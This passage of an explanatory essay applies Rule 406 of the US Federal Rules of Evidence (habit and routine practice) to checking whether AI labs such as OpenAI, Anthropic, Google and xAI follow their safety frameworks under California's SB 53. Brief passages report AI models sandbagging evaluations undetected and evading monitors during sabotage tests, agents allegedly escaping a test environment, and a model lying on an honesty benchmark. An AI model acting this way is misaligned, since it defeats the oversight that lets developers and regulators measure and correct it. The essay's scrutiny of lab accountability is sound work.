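# Proving whether AI labs follow their written safety procedures: Rule 406 and evidence of routine practice

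## What Rule 406 allows and what AI safety frameworks promise

Rule 406 is one of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what evidence US federal courts may hear. It lets a party prove what a person or organisation did on one occasion by showing what they regularly do. Lawyers use it mostly in ordinary disputes, such as whether an insurer posted a cancellation notice or a surgeon warned a patient of a known risk.

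Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies each publish a safety framework, a document that states how the company will assess severe risks from its AI models and what it will do about them. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether staff do so, because the testing, meetings and sign-offs happen in private. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem, since they often have to decide what a business routinely does from employees' testimony and surviving records. Their methods may help anyone who wants to check whether an AI lab follows its framework.

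### The rule in plain words

Under Rule 406 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2023), a court may admit evidence of a person's habit or an organisation's routine practice to prove that the person or organisation acted the same way on a particular occasion. The court may admit this evidence even if nothing corroborates it and nobody saw the event. The current wording dates from 2011, when the rule-makers restyled all the rules without meaning to change any result.

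An insurer might say it mailed a notice to a customer on 3 March, while the customer swears it never arrived. Nobody at the firm remembers the letter, because two hundred like it go out every day. But the mailroom clerk can testify that every working day for six years, she has emptied the out-tray at four in the afternoon, franked the letters and handed them to the carrier. Under Rule 406, the judge may let the jury hear this testimony, and the jury may infer that the notice went out on 3 March with the rest of the mail.

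The clerk's evidence works because it is narrow. In its notes to the rule, the advisory committee took its account of habit from Charles McCormick's treatise on evidence. McCormick defines character as a general description of someone's disposition, for instance towards honesty or care. A habit is "one's regular response to a repeated specific situation", such as taking a particular staircase two steps at a time or giving the hand signal for a left turn. Routine practice is the equivalent of habit in an organisation, with a trigger (letters in the tray at four o'clock) and a required response (putting them in the sack).

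Evidence of character is much more restricted than evidence of habit. Under Rule 404, a party may not use a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. The customer's lawyer cannot argue that the clerk is careless and so probably lost the letter. The drafters' notes explain the ban by quoting California's law revision commission, which thought such evidence "of slight probative value" and feared that it tempts a jury to reward good people and punish bad ones, whatever actually happened. The ban doesn't cover habit because people follow their habits far more consistently than they act in character. Rule 404 also allows evidence of other acts to prove something besides character, such as knowledge, so the customer might still use earlier missing letters to prove that the manager knew of the problem.

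Much of what people call habit fails the test. In *Levin v. United States*, a 1964 case that the drafters cite, a man accused of larceny by trick offered testimony about his religious habits to suggest that he had been at home keeping the Sabbath. The appeals court held that the trial judge had properly excluded it. Religious observance lacked "invariable regularity", and the court doubted that it could ever be invariable because it involves choice. That reasoning bears on AI labs because deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes a good deal of judgement, unlike posting a letter. A lab can have a routine of holding a review before each release and recording the reasons for the outcome, but it is much harder to see how it could have a routine of reaching the right outcome.

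Admitting evidence of a routine also does not establish that the routine was followed. Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable, and the drafters' notes on that rule quote McCormick again: "A brick is not a wall." The jury may hear the clerk's testimony and still believe the customer. Many courts used to require corroboration, some further sign that this letter had gone out, before they would admit evidence of an organisation's routine. The drafters dropped that requirement on the ground that it concerns whether the evidence is enough to establish the fact, not whether it is admissible. A judge may still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 when the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value.

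A ruling that a trial judge properly admitted evidence of a company's routine means that the evidence was worth hearing, not that the company reliably followed the routine. This distinction is easy to miss when borrowing from the case law, and it matters because someone checking an AI lab wants to know whether the lab reliably follows its procedures.

### What a safety framework is

The evaluation group METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

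The documents differ a good deal, but most have the same basic structure. The developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and defines a threshold for each. It promises to test its models against the thresholds, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft and add safeguards against misuse. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey covered safeguards on deployment. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development altogether. Outsiders care most about these promises to halt, and a lab may go for years without having to keep one.

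Three companies' frameworks matter most in late 2026, and two of the three companies have more than one document:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. When it announced version 3.0 in February, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary. For the purposes of California law Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.
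- OpenAI has its older Preparedness Framework and, since 28 May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework. Announcing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law demands. The newer one is the framework that OpenAI designates for California law.
- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind applies, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. It was in use in the autumn: Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes an assessment of that model under the framework.

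Anyone checking compliance therefore has to determine which document, and which version of it, was in force on a given day. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

AI safety frameworks also mix statements about character with commitments to specific habits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says "We build for safety at every step", which describes a disposition and, like a motorist's claim to be a careful driver, is hard to verify. A few pages later, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Evidence of routine practice is useful only for promises of this second kind, because the situation recurs with each model and it is possible to check whether the document exists.

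### What California requires

Until recently, a lab that ignored its framework risked little beyond embarrassment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, changed this for what it calls large frontier developers. These companies have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

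The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

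A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with such a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses, its use of outside assessors, and the internal governance it uses to ensure that staff carry out the rest. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under the framework and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

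Separately, the law bars a large developer from materially false or misleading statements about whether it has put its framework into practice and is following it. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company with just enough revenue to fall under the law, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a lab that skipped the same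 test on five models would owe one penalty or five.

New York's RAISE Act puts comparable duties on large developers. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess and mitigate severe risks under their own safety and security frameworks.

Anyone can detect some breaches of the California law by checking a company's website. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. But a website would not show that staff ran a test late or finished a review in five minutes. To find that out, somebody has to establish what people inside the company did.

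A suit for these penalties would ordinarily go to a California court, where the state's Evidence Code applies rather than the federal rules. But section 1105 of that code likewise admits habit and custom as proof of conduct on a specified occasion, and the drafters of Rule 406 cited California's example when they dropped the old requirement that there be no eyewitness.

### Three inferences

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a lab tested a certain model before release, as its framework requires. The answer could involve three different inferences, which people easily confuse.

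One inference goes from a document to a practice. The firm's handbook requires the clerk to empty the tray at four, so presumably she does. This is the weakest of the three inferences, and a review by Anthropic illustrates why. The company's log of changes to its policy still includes the results of an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities, which risks underestimating them. Those in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk, and it may well be right, but someone who read only the policy would have known none of it. The admission is believable because it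 runs against the company's interest, but no outsider could tell whether the list was complete.

Part of Anthropic's remedy was to lengthen the interval in its policy from three months to six. A lab can bring its promises and conduct into line by changing either one. GovAI, writing about the 2026 rewrite of the same policy, thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. That may be right, but it means a clean compliance record can result from modest promises as easily as from careful staff.

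Another inference goes from observed occasions to a practice. The clerk emptied the tray at four on hundreds of days, so emptying it at four is the mailroom's practice. For a lab, the occasions might be successive model releases, and the observation might be that a finished risk assessment preceded each one. The drafters of Rule 406 declined to set a figure for how many occasions are needed or how consistent they must be, but they named "adequacy of sampling and uniformity of response" as the key factors.

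Once the practice is established, a party can use it to show what happened on one occasion. For example, the mailroom empties the tray every day at four, so it did so on 3 March. Rule 406 allows only this inference. It has no provision on how to prove that the routine exists, whereas Rule 405 lists the permitted ways to prove character (reputation, opinion and, in some cases, specific instances of conduct). Judges have had to work out case by case how a routine can be proved, as they decide whether a party has laid a foundation, the preliminary showing that the routine exists.

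A checker of AI labs can borrow this work on the foundation. The checker will seldom be a judge, and the rules of evidence will not bind a reviewer hired by a company or a regulator, so she could consider a lab's reputation for seriousness. The old worry about character still applies, because a reviewer with a strong impression that the lab's people are careful can easily rely on it instead of finding out what they did.

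### When the practice is itself in dispute

In the mailroom case, the routine matters only as evidence of what happened to one envelope. In other cases, the routine is itself the issue in dispute, and Rule 406 does not apply.

The notes to Rule 404 draw the same distinction for character. When a crash victim sues a car's owner for lending it to an incompetent driver, the driver's incompetence is an element of the claim. The drafters saw no problem of relevance there, and under Rule 405 the victim can prove the incompetence with specific instances of bad driving. A company's practice can be in issue in the same way. Suppose a lab announces that it tests every model before release, and someone alleges that the announcement was false. The lab's routine practice is then itself a fact of consequence, so evidence of it is relevant under Rule 401 without any inference about what the lab did on another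 occasion. Each untested release counts directly against the truth of the announcement.

Both kinds of dispute can arise under SB 53. A charge that a developer didn't follow its framework when it released a particular model concerns a single occasion, and if direct evidence is lacking, the lab's routine may be the best indication of what happened. If the charge is that the developer made a misleading statement about its compliance in general, the routine itself is in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 under older state laws, includes the second kind of charge. It alleges that the company assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment.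 To decide whether the assurance was true, a court would need to know how the company ordinarily ran those tests.

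## Turning a written commitment into something that can be counted

Before measuring how often a lab's staff follow a clause in its safety framework, a reviewer has to decide what counts as following it. She should decide this before she looks at what staff did, because knowing how a launch turned out can affect how generously she reads a vague clause. She can define compliance by rewriting the clause in four parts: a trigger, a required response, a deadline, and a record that would exist if staff had complied.

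Compliance with the mailroom's rule is easy to count because the trigger and required response are already plain, the deadline is the end of the day, and the franking machine's log is the record. Some framework clauses are almost as easy. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing any material update, with a justification, in a changelog within 30 days. The trigger is a material update, the required response is a changelog entry with reasons, and the dated entry is also the record. Anyone who keeps old copies of the document can check compliance.

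A commitment needs a deadline before anyone can count departures from it, because otherwise staff who haven't done something can always say that they are about to. Anthropic could report that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late only because its policy set an interval. The example framework that METR (2025) released for companies to reuse has a separate heading for timing. A commitment also needs to produce a record, because a reviewer mostly learns of departures from gaps in the record. If staff could run a test without leaving a trace, a missing trace is poor evidence that they skipped it. The reviewer should therefore look for a document that staff could hardly avoid producing, such as the test's output files, rather than a memo they might not have written.

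Older industries such as aviation and nuclear power have a stricter version of the same idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adapts their practice into 65 criteria and scores twelve AI companies against them. The criteria include paired thresholds, meaning that when an indicator of risk reaches a stated level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach a stated level too, so both the trigger and the required response have numbers attached. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scoring involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and several companies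 have since rewritten their frameworks. But a company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so immature science can't explain all of the vagueness.

### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as influence operations; and loss of control. It defines numbered tiers of model capability for every category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In the cyber category, a Tier 1 model offers little beyond public resources and known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The loss-of-control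 tiers depend on how autonomous a model is and how well it evades monitoring.

The central sentence is "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". OpenAI adds that covered models undergo evaluations before deployment to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. It also undertakes to document the results in a Model Report and to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting" at launch. The clause can then be rewritten like this:

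| Part | What OpenAI's text supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered model is about to go to outside users | Whether a preview, an update or a smaller sibling model counts separately |
| Required response | Estimate the model's risk using the tiers | When an estimate is "appropriate and practicable" |
| Deadline | Before deployment | Very little, since launch dates are public |
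| Record | A Model Report, with details published at launch | Whether the published details must include the tier |

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times that year. According to Forlini, OpenAI assigned no tier in any category when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The missing loss-of-control assessment drew particular criticism because OpenAI had recently been warning the public about that danger. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

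The allegation, at least as Forlini describes it, attributes firmer commitments to OpenAI than the company's framework contains. In her account, the framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a tier in all four categories and taking different mitigations at each tier. But the document has no tiers for manipulation, specifies no particular mitigations for any tier, and contains no express promise to publish a model's tier. The words "where appropriate and practicable" also give the company room to argue that it was not bound to act.

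OpenAI's reply is also incomplete. The company did rate these models, but on the Preparedness scale, whose upper grades are High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family (Sol, Terra and Luna) High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, as the preview's card did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The two scales nearly coincide for cyber risk, so a reader could translate one into the other. OpenAI describes Critical as the ability to discover and exploit unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction, which is roughly Tier 3.

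The translation is less reliable elsewhere, because the two documents set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The newer governance framework includes incidents with just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model could therefore pose a risk covered by the governance framework but fall well below the threshold in the older document.

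For loss of control, there may be no commitment to turn into something countable, since the Preparedness Framework, as the Midas Project points out, contains no assessment of that risk as such. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The governance framework's Tier 2 for loss of control includes reliably evading detection, even by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. The tests therefore bear directly on the choice of tier, and OpenAI described the results at some length, but the Midas Project could not find a statement of which tier they supported.

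The framework contains no duty to publish, but California's statute may supply one, because it requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. If OpenAI decided on a tier for Astra internally, a summary that omits it is hard to call complete. If OpenAI never decided on one, the question is whether doing so was impracticable, and nothing in the reply that Forlini quotes suggests it was.

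The size of the problem depends on the reading. If OpenAI owed a published tier in every category, three releases should have produced twelve tiers and produced none. Leaving out manipulation, which has no tiers to assign, reduces the twelve to nine. If Preparedness ratings count as equivalents for cyber offence and for weapons, up to six of the nine are filled and the three gaps all concern loss of control. If OpenAI owed only an internal estimate where practicable, no outsider can give a figure at all. Even the number of occasions is arguable, because the preview and the July release involved the same three models with the same ratings. (Three occasions would prove little about a practice in any case.)

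OpenAI has had opportunities to add the tiers since. The Astra card's change log lists six revisions between 9 and 29 September, four of them after the allegation became public, and none adds a tier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life sciences model, has risk headings for the three Preparedness categories, which are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, uses the same three headings for its capability assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes determinations from that card that are all on the older scale. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, and only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. It looks as though OpenAI has kept its old format, though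 a tier could appear deeper in a card or in a separate Model Report.

Not every new card counts as an occasion for following the commitment, because the governance framework covers only models that meet the legal definitions. The index on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes cards for an image classifier, an image generator and other products, along with several addenda to earlier cards. A reviewer should therefore set a rule for which releases count before she opens the cards.

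### When the wording decides the answer

The Midas Project had accused OpenAI once before, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before launch.

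OpenAI answered that it needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

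The watchdog counts the launch as an occasion when OpenAI's framework applied and the company departed from it. OpenAI maintains that the trigger never occurred, which would remove the launch from the denominator. OpenAI's version of the trigger is also very hard for an outsider to detect, because the company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replies that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is some evidence of long-range autonomy, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of a threshold.

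OpenAI published its interpretation together with the launch that the interpretation excused, which is awkward for the company. Documents from the weeks before the launch would be more useful here than further argument about grammar. If the advisory group's notes already list autonomy as a condition for the safeguards, staff were following that reading. If the condition first appears in the safety report, it looks like an afterthought. The report also seems inconsistent. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that OpenAI writes in the introduction of "activating associated safeguards" but concedes many pages later that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

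Gallagher's article is also the source for two similar disputes, and she writes for the Midas Project, so the positions of Google and xAI are given here as an accuser reports them. Google's framework, as she quotes it, calls for evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When pressed, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these had shown the launch to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with its own model card.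 Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think may have been running on the new model all along, but this has not been established.

Most people would call a rise of more than 53 points material, and Gemini 3 Pro is the right comparison because Google was relying on that model's evaluations. But Google could fairly argue that a model may get better at puzzles by reasoning for longer without becoming more dangerous, and that "performance" in a safety framework ought to mean performance in the risk areas. The quoted phrase leaves this open, but a numerical threshold would settle it, such as a ten-point rise on any of a named set of tests. If Google did run additional evaluations before launch, it may have complied with the clause even on the stricter reading. The remaining complaint would be that nobody outside the company could see a record of it.

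A numerical threshold doesn't always settle whether a company followed its rule, either. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that, as Gallagher describes it, clearly bars the company from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that takes actions on its own. xAI's position has some merit, since a test of truthfulness in conversation may reveal little about a coding tool, but the company could have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. That counts as compliance, although a careful reviewer would ask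 how xAI arrived at a score so close to the limit.

These disputes count as three occasions and three departures under the watchdog's readings, but as at most one occasion (Deep Think, if Google thought new evaluations were due) and no departures under the companies' readings. Publishing only one tally takes a side, so a reviewer who can't settle a reading in advance should publish both. Contract lawyers often resolve an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. It's uncertain whether a court would treat a safety framework that way, but the rule seems fair for reviewers, since a lab writes the text alone and can amend it whenever it likes.

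### Which text governs

According to Gallagher, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's law took effect, in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the voluntary policy and dropped its central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

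For the statutory duty to follow a framework, the text that governs is the one the company publishes to satisfy the statute, which here is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't breach that duty. It might still cause legal trouble, because the statute's ban on misleading statements extends to a developer's management of catastrophic risk in general. For evidence of routine practice, the legal status of the document matters much less. A voluntary policy can give rise to a routine as readily as a legal duty can. If Anthropic's staff carry out the voluntary policy's review steps at every launch, then that is Anthropic's practice. A reviewer should keep two tallies, one for each document, and say which is which. (Gallagher's further worry, that a lab can easily pass an audit against a thin framework, is a reason to look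 at both.)

Whether a clause is binding can also change over time. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February, it treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under California law. The Frontier Governance Framework has since taken over that role. OpenAI says the newer framework applies "relevant parts" of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations. But the newer framework also refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployments, and it is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix part of the binding text.

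When a company revises a document, the reviewer should judge each occasion by the version in force on the day of the trigger. She should combine counts from before and after the revision only if the trigger and the required response stayed the same. Anthropic, for example, lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six. If a round of evaluations came after four months while the old version was in force, a reviewer who applied the new version would wrongly count it as on time.

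Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of companies' commitments and found that some had become weaker or less specific without clear justification. They concluded that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding without change logs and stated reasons. California's requirement to publish a justification for each material change should help, though a company can comply with an uninformative one. A reviewer can do a little better by comparing the dates of revisions and launches. If a lab relaxes a clause two weeks before a launch that would have breached it, the tally will show no departure, but the reviewer should still report the sequence.

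There are serious arguments for letting labs rewrite their promises, though not for letting them do so without explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the new version partly by arguing, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that the old one created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But a sharp trigger with a costly response gives a company a motive to find that the trigger hasn't occurred, and this can distort the capability assessment before there is anything to count. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued, also according to Gallagher, that the law is stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes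 too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

### Which clauses can have a routine

A simple test is to imagine giving the clause, along with the lab's internal records of a launch, to two careful people outside the company who can't confer. If they would agree on whether the trigger occurred and on whether staff responded in time, the clause is specific enough to have a routine, provided the trigger comes round regularly. If they would disagree, a tally of departures reflects the reader as much as the lab. OpenAI's governance framework contains clauses of both kinds:

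| OpenAI's commitment | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Passes, apart from some doubt about "material" |
| Evaluate covered models before deployment | Passes: each launch has a date, and tests leave output |
| Document why a model's risks are acceptable | Passes as to whether the document exists, not whether it is right |
| Decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for the most capable models | Passes, if staff record decisions not to update |
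| Withhold a model if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Fails: OpenAI sets no measurable limit on what is acceptable |
| Seek input from outside experts | Fails: OpenAI says only that it "may" do so |

The expert clause fails because it only permits consultation, so a company can't violate it. If OpenAI still consulted outside experts before every launch for years, that would be a routine in the ordinary sense of Rule 406, even though the company had never promised it. A later launch without them would break no commitment but would still be worth asking about.

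A commitment to withhold a model is the hardest kind to turn into a count. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. The researchers acknowledge that such vagueness may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled. A reviewer can still count how often someone with authority made a decision and recorded it before launch.

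A small amendment could make the tier clause countable. Two readers would agree on when OpenAI launched a model and on whether its card contains a tier, but not on whether a tier was "appropriate and practicable". If OpenAI undertook to publish either a tier or a reason for omitting it, for every covered launch and every category, readers could tell whether each launch complied, and the company would keep its discretion. OpenAI has not promised this, so omitting a reason is not a departure today. California could ask for such a promise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state is making as it begins to implement the law.

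## Proving what staff do: the policy itself, witnesses and records

After rewriting a clause in this way, a reviewer still has to find out what staff do. The easiest evidence to get is the policy itself. Companies write procedures because they want staff to follow them, and people can lose their jobs for ignoring them, so a written rule makes it somewhat more likely that staff do what it requires. Judges tend to want more than the document. They give a policy much more weight when someone can testify that the organisation announced it and checked that staff complied.

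The policy in *Wetherill v. University of Chicago* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1983) was the protocol for a medical study. In the early 1950s, doctors at the university's hospitals tested diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, in a trial involving about 2,000 pregnant women. Two daughters of patients later sued, claiming that the drug had injured them before birth, and their mothers were ready to testify that nobody had ever mentioned a study. The university couldn't contradict the mothers directly because nobody could identify the doctor who had treated one of them, and the other's doctor apparently couldn't remember what he had told her.

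The university therefore offered evidence of its routine. The lead doctor's published report on the study described what staff told each patient. Four of the 21 doctors would testify that they had always explained the experiment and asked for consent, and several patients would say the same. The daughters objected that this proved nothing about the two doctors who had treated their mothers. Judge Shadur answered that the objection would have merit only if the study's organisers had failed to set a uniform protocol and tell the doctors about it. One division head had testified that the department held a special meeting to explain the protocol, and that each division head monitored his subordinates. The judge let the evidence in because a jury could find from this that the treating doctors belonged to an organisation with a policy of asking for consent.

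The announcement and the monitoring matter because they connect one employee's conduct to another's. That connection was missing in the First Circuit's *United States v. Newman* (1992). A police officer accused of beating a handcuffed prisoner wanted a sergeant to testify about which cell bar officers used for handcuffing. But the sergeant said there was no rule or practice and the officers on duty decided for themselves. Partly for that reason, the appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It added that it knew of no case in which an organisation's routine, by itself, had counted as evidence of what a particular member did. Before a reviewer treats one team's testing at an AI lab as a sign of what another team does, she should ask who told both teams about the clause and who checked on them.

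*Wetherill* is also a warning, because the judge decided only that a jury could hear the university's evidence. The daughters said they could produce 15 patients who had never heard of the study. The judge replied that testimony from less than 1 per cent of the patients would reduce the weight of the university's evidence but not keep it out. Published accounts of the Chicago trial now state that nobody told any of the women they were in a study. If those accounts are right, the university had assembled four doctors, six patients and a published report as evidence of a routine that did not exist.

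The closest case to one resting on a manual alone is the Federal Circuit's *Welch v. United States* (2012). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had to prove that it had mailed two tax notices before a deadline at the end of 2000. Its manual requires a mailing log, Form 3877, which a postal worker checks against the envelopes, signs and dates. The government could not produce a proper log for either notice, and it conceded that there was no evidence that the IRS's Manhattan appeals office used the form in those years. In the court's view, an agency must show that it followed the manual, not merely that the manual exists, to earn a presumption that it mailed a notice. Without the log, the IRS needed other evidence that each notice existed and was mailed on time. It had enough for the 1992 tax year, including a date-stamped copy with the right address, but not for 1995, and the court ruled for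 the taxpayers, who had paid $725,205.

Strictly speaking, *Welch* concerns how much evidence is enough, not what Rule 406 lets in, which makes it more useful to a reviewer.

Staff may also follow one part of a policy and ignore another. In a 2012 case about a suicide in a county jail, the Eighth Circuit recounted an employee's testimony that the jail taught its written suicide policy to new staff at orientation, but that staff did not keep the suicide notebook or record the daily assessments that the policy required. A colleague had not yet had the orientation when the inmate died and could not remember whether she had known of the policy. In a 2014 jail case, the Eighth Circuit described evidence that staff routinely ignored an unwritten rule about locking cell doors at night. The guard said that his superior never questioned this for almost three months. A reviewer therefore has to establish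 each clause separately, because proof that a lab tests its models before launch does not prove that it also documents its reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

### When staff routinely depart from the written terms

A routine can also contradict the document. In the Seventh Circuit case *Rosenburg v. Lincoln American Life Insurance Company* (1989), David Rosenburg, a police officer in Granite City, Illinois, had been unable to insure his newborn daughter Desiree, who had a heart defect. In July 1985, agents of Lincoln American Life were selling policies to the city's employees, and Rosenburg testified that one of them, Paul John, told him the company could not refuse Desiree's application. The next day, John filled in the forms and Rosenburg signed them. Rosenburg said that when he asked what would happen if something happened to Desiree right after he signed, John and a man who introduced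 himself as John's supervisor both told him she would be covered.

The form stated in bold type that cover would begin only when head office approved the application, subject to payment of the first premium. An underwriter at head office obtained a report from Desiree's doctor and turned her down. The rejection letter arrived in September. Desiree died in November, and Lincoln refused to pay.

On the written terms, Lincoln had a strong case. The Rosenburgs replied that its agents habitually waived the conditions when they sold a policy, and that the company invoked them when a claim came in. Five witnesses supported this. The city's payroll supervisor had attended a sales talk and heard an agent say that anyone who signed up that day would be covered at once, along with their family, without a medical examination. The city's comptroller remembered an assurance that nobody would need a physical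 examination. Ailene Shaw, an administrative assistant at Lincoln, testified that the company knew its agents had promised guaranteed cover for dependants in other cities, and that it had compiled a list of those cities. She had told a city employee that Granite City might be among them, and a manager reprimanded her for it. The other two witnesses were that employee and Rosenburg.

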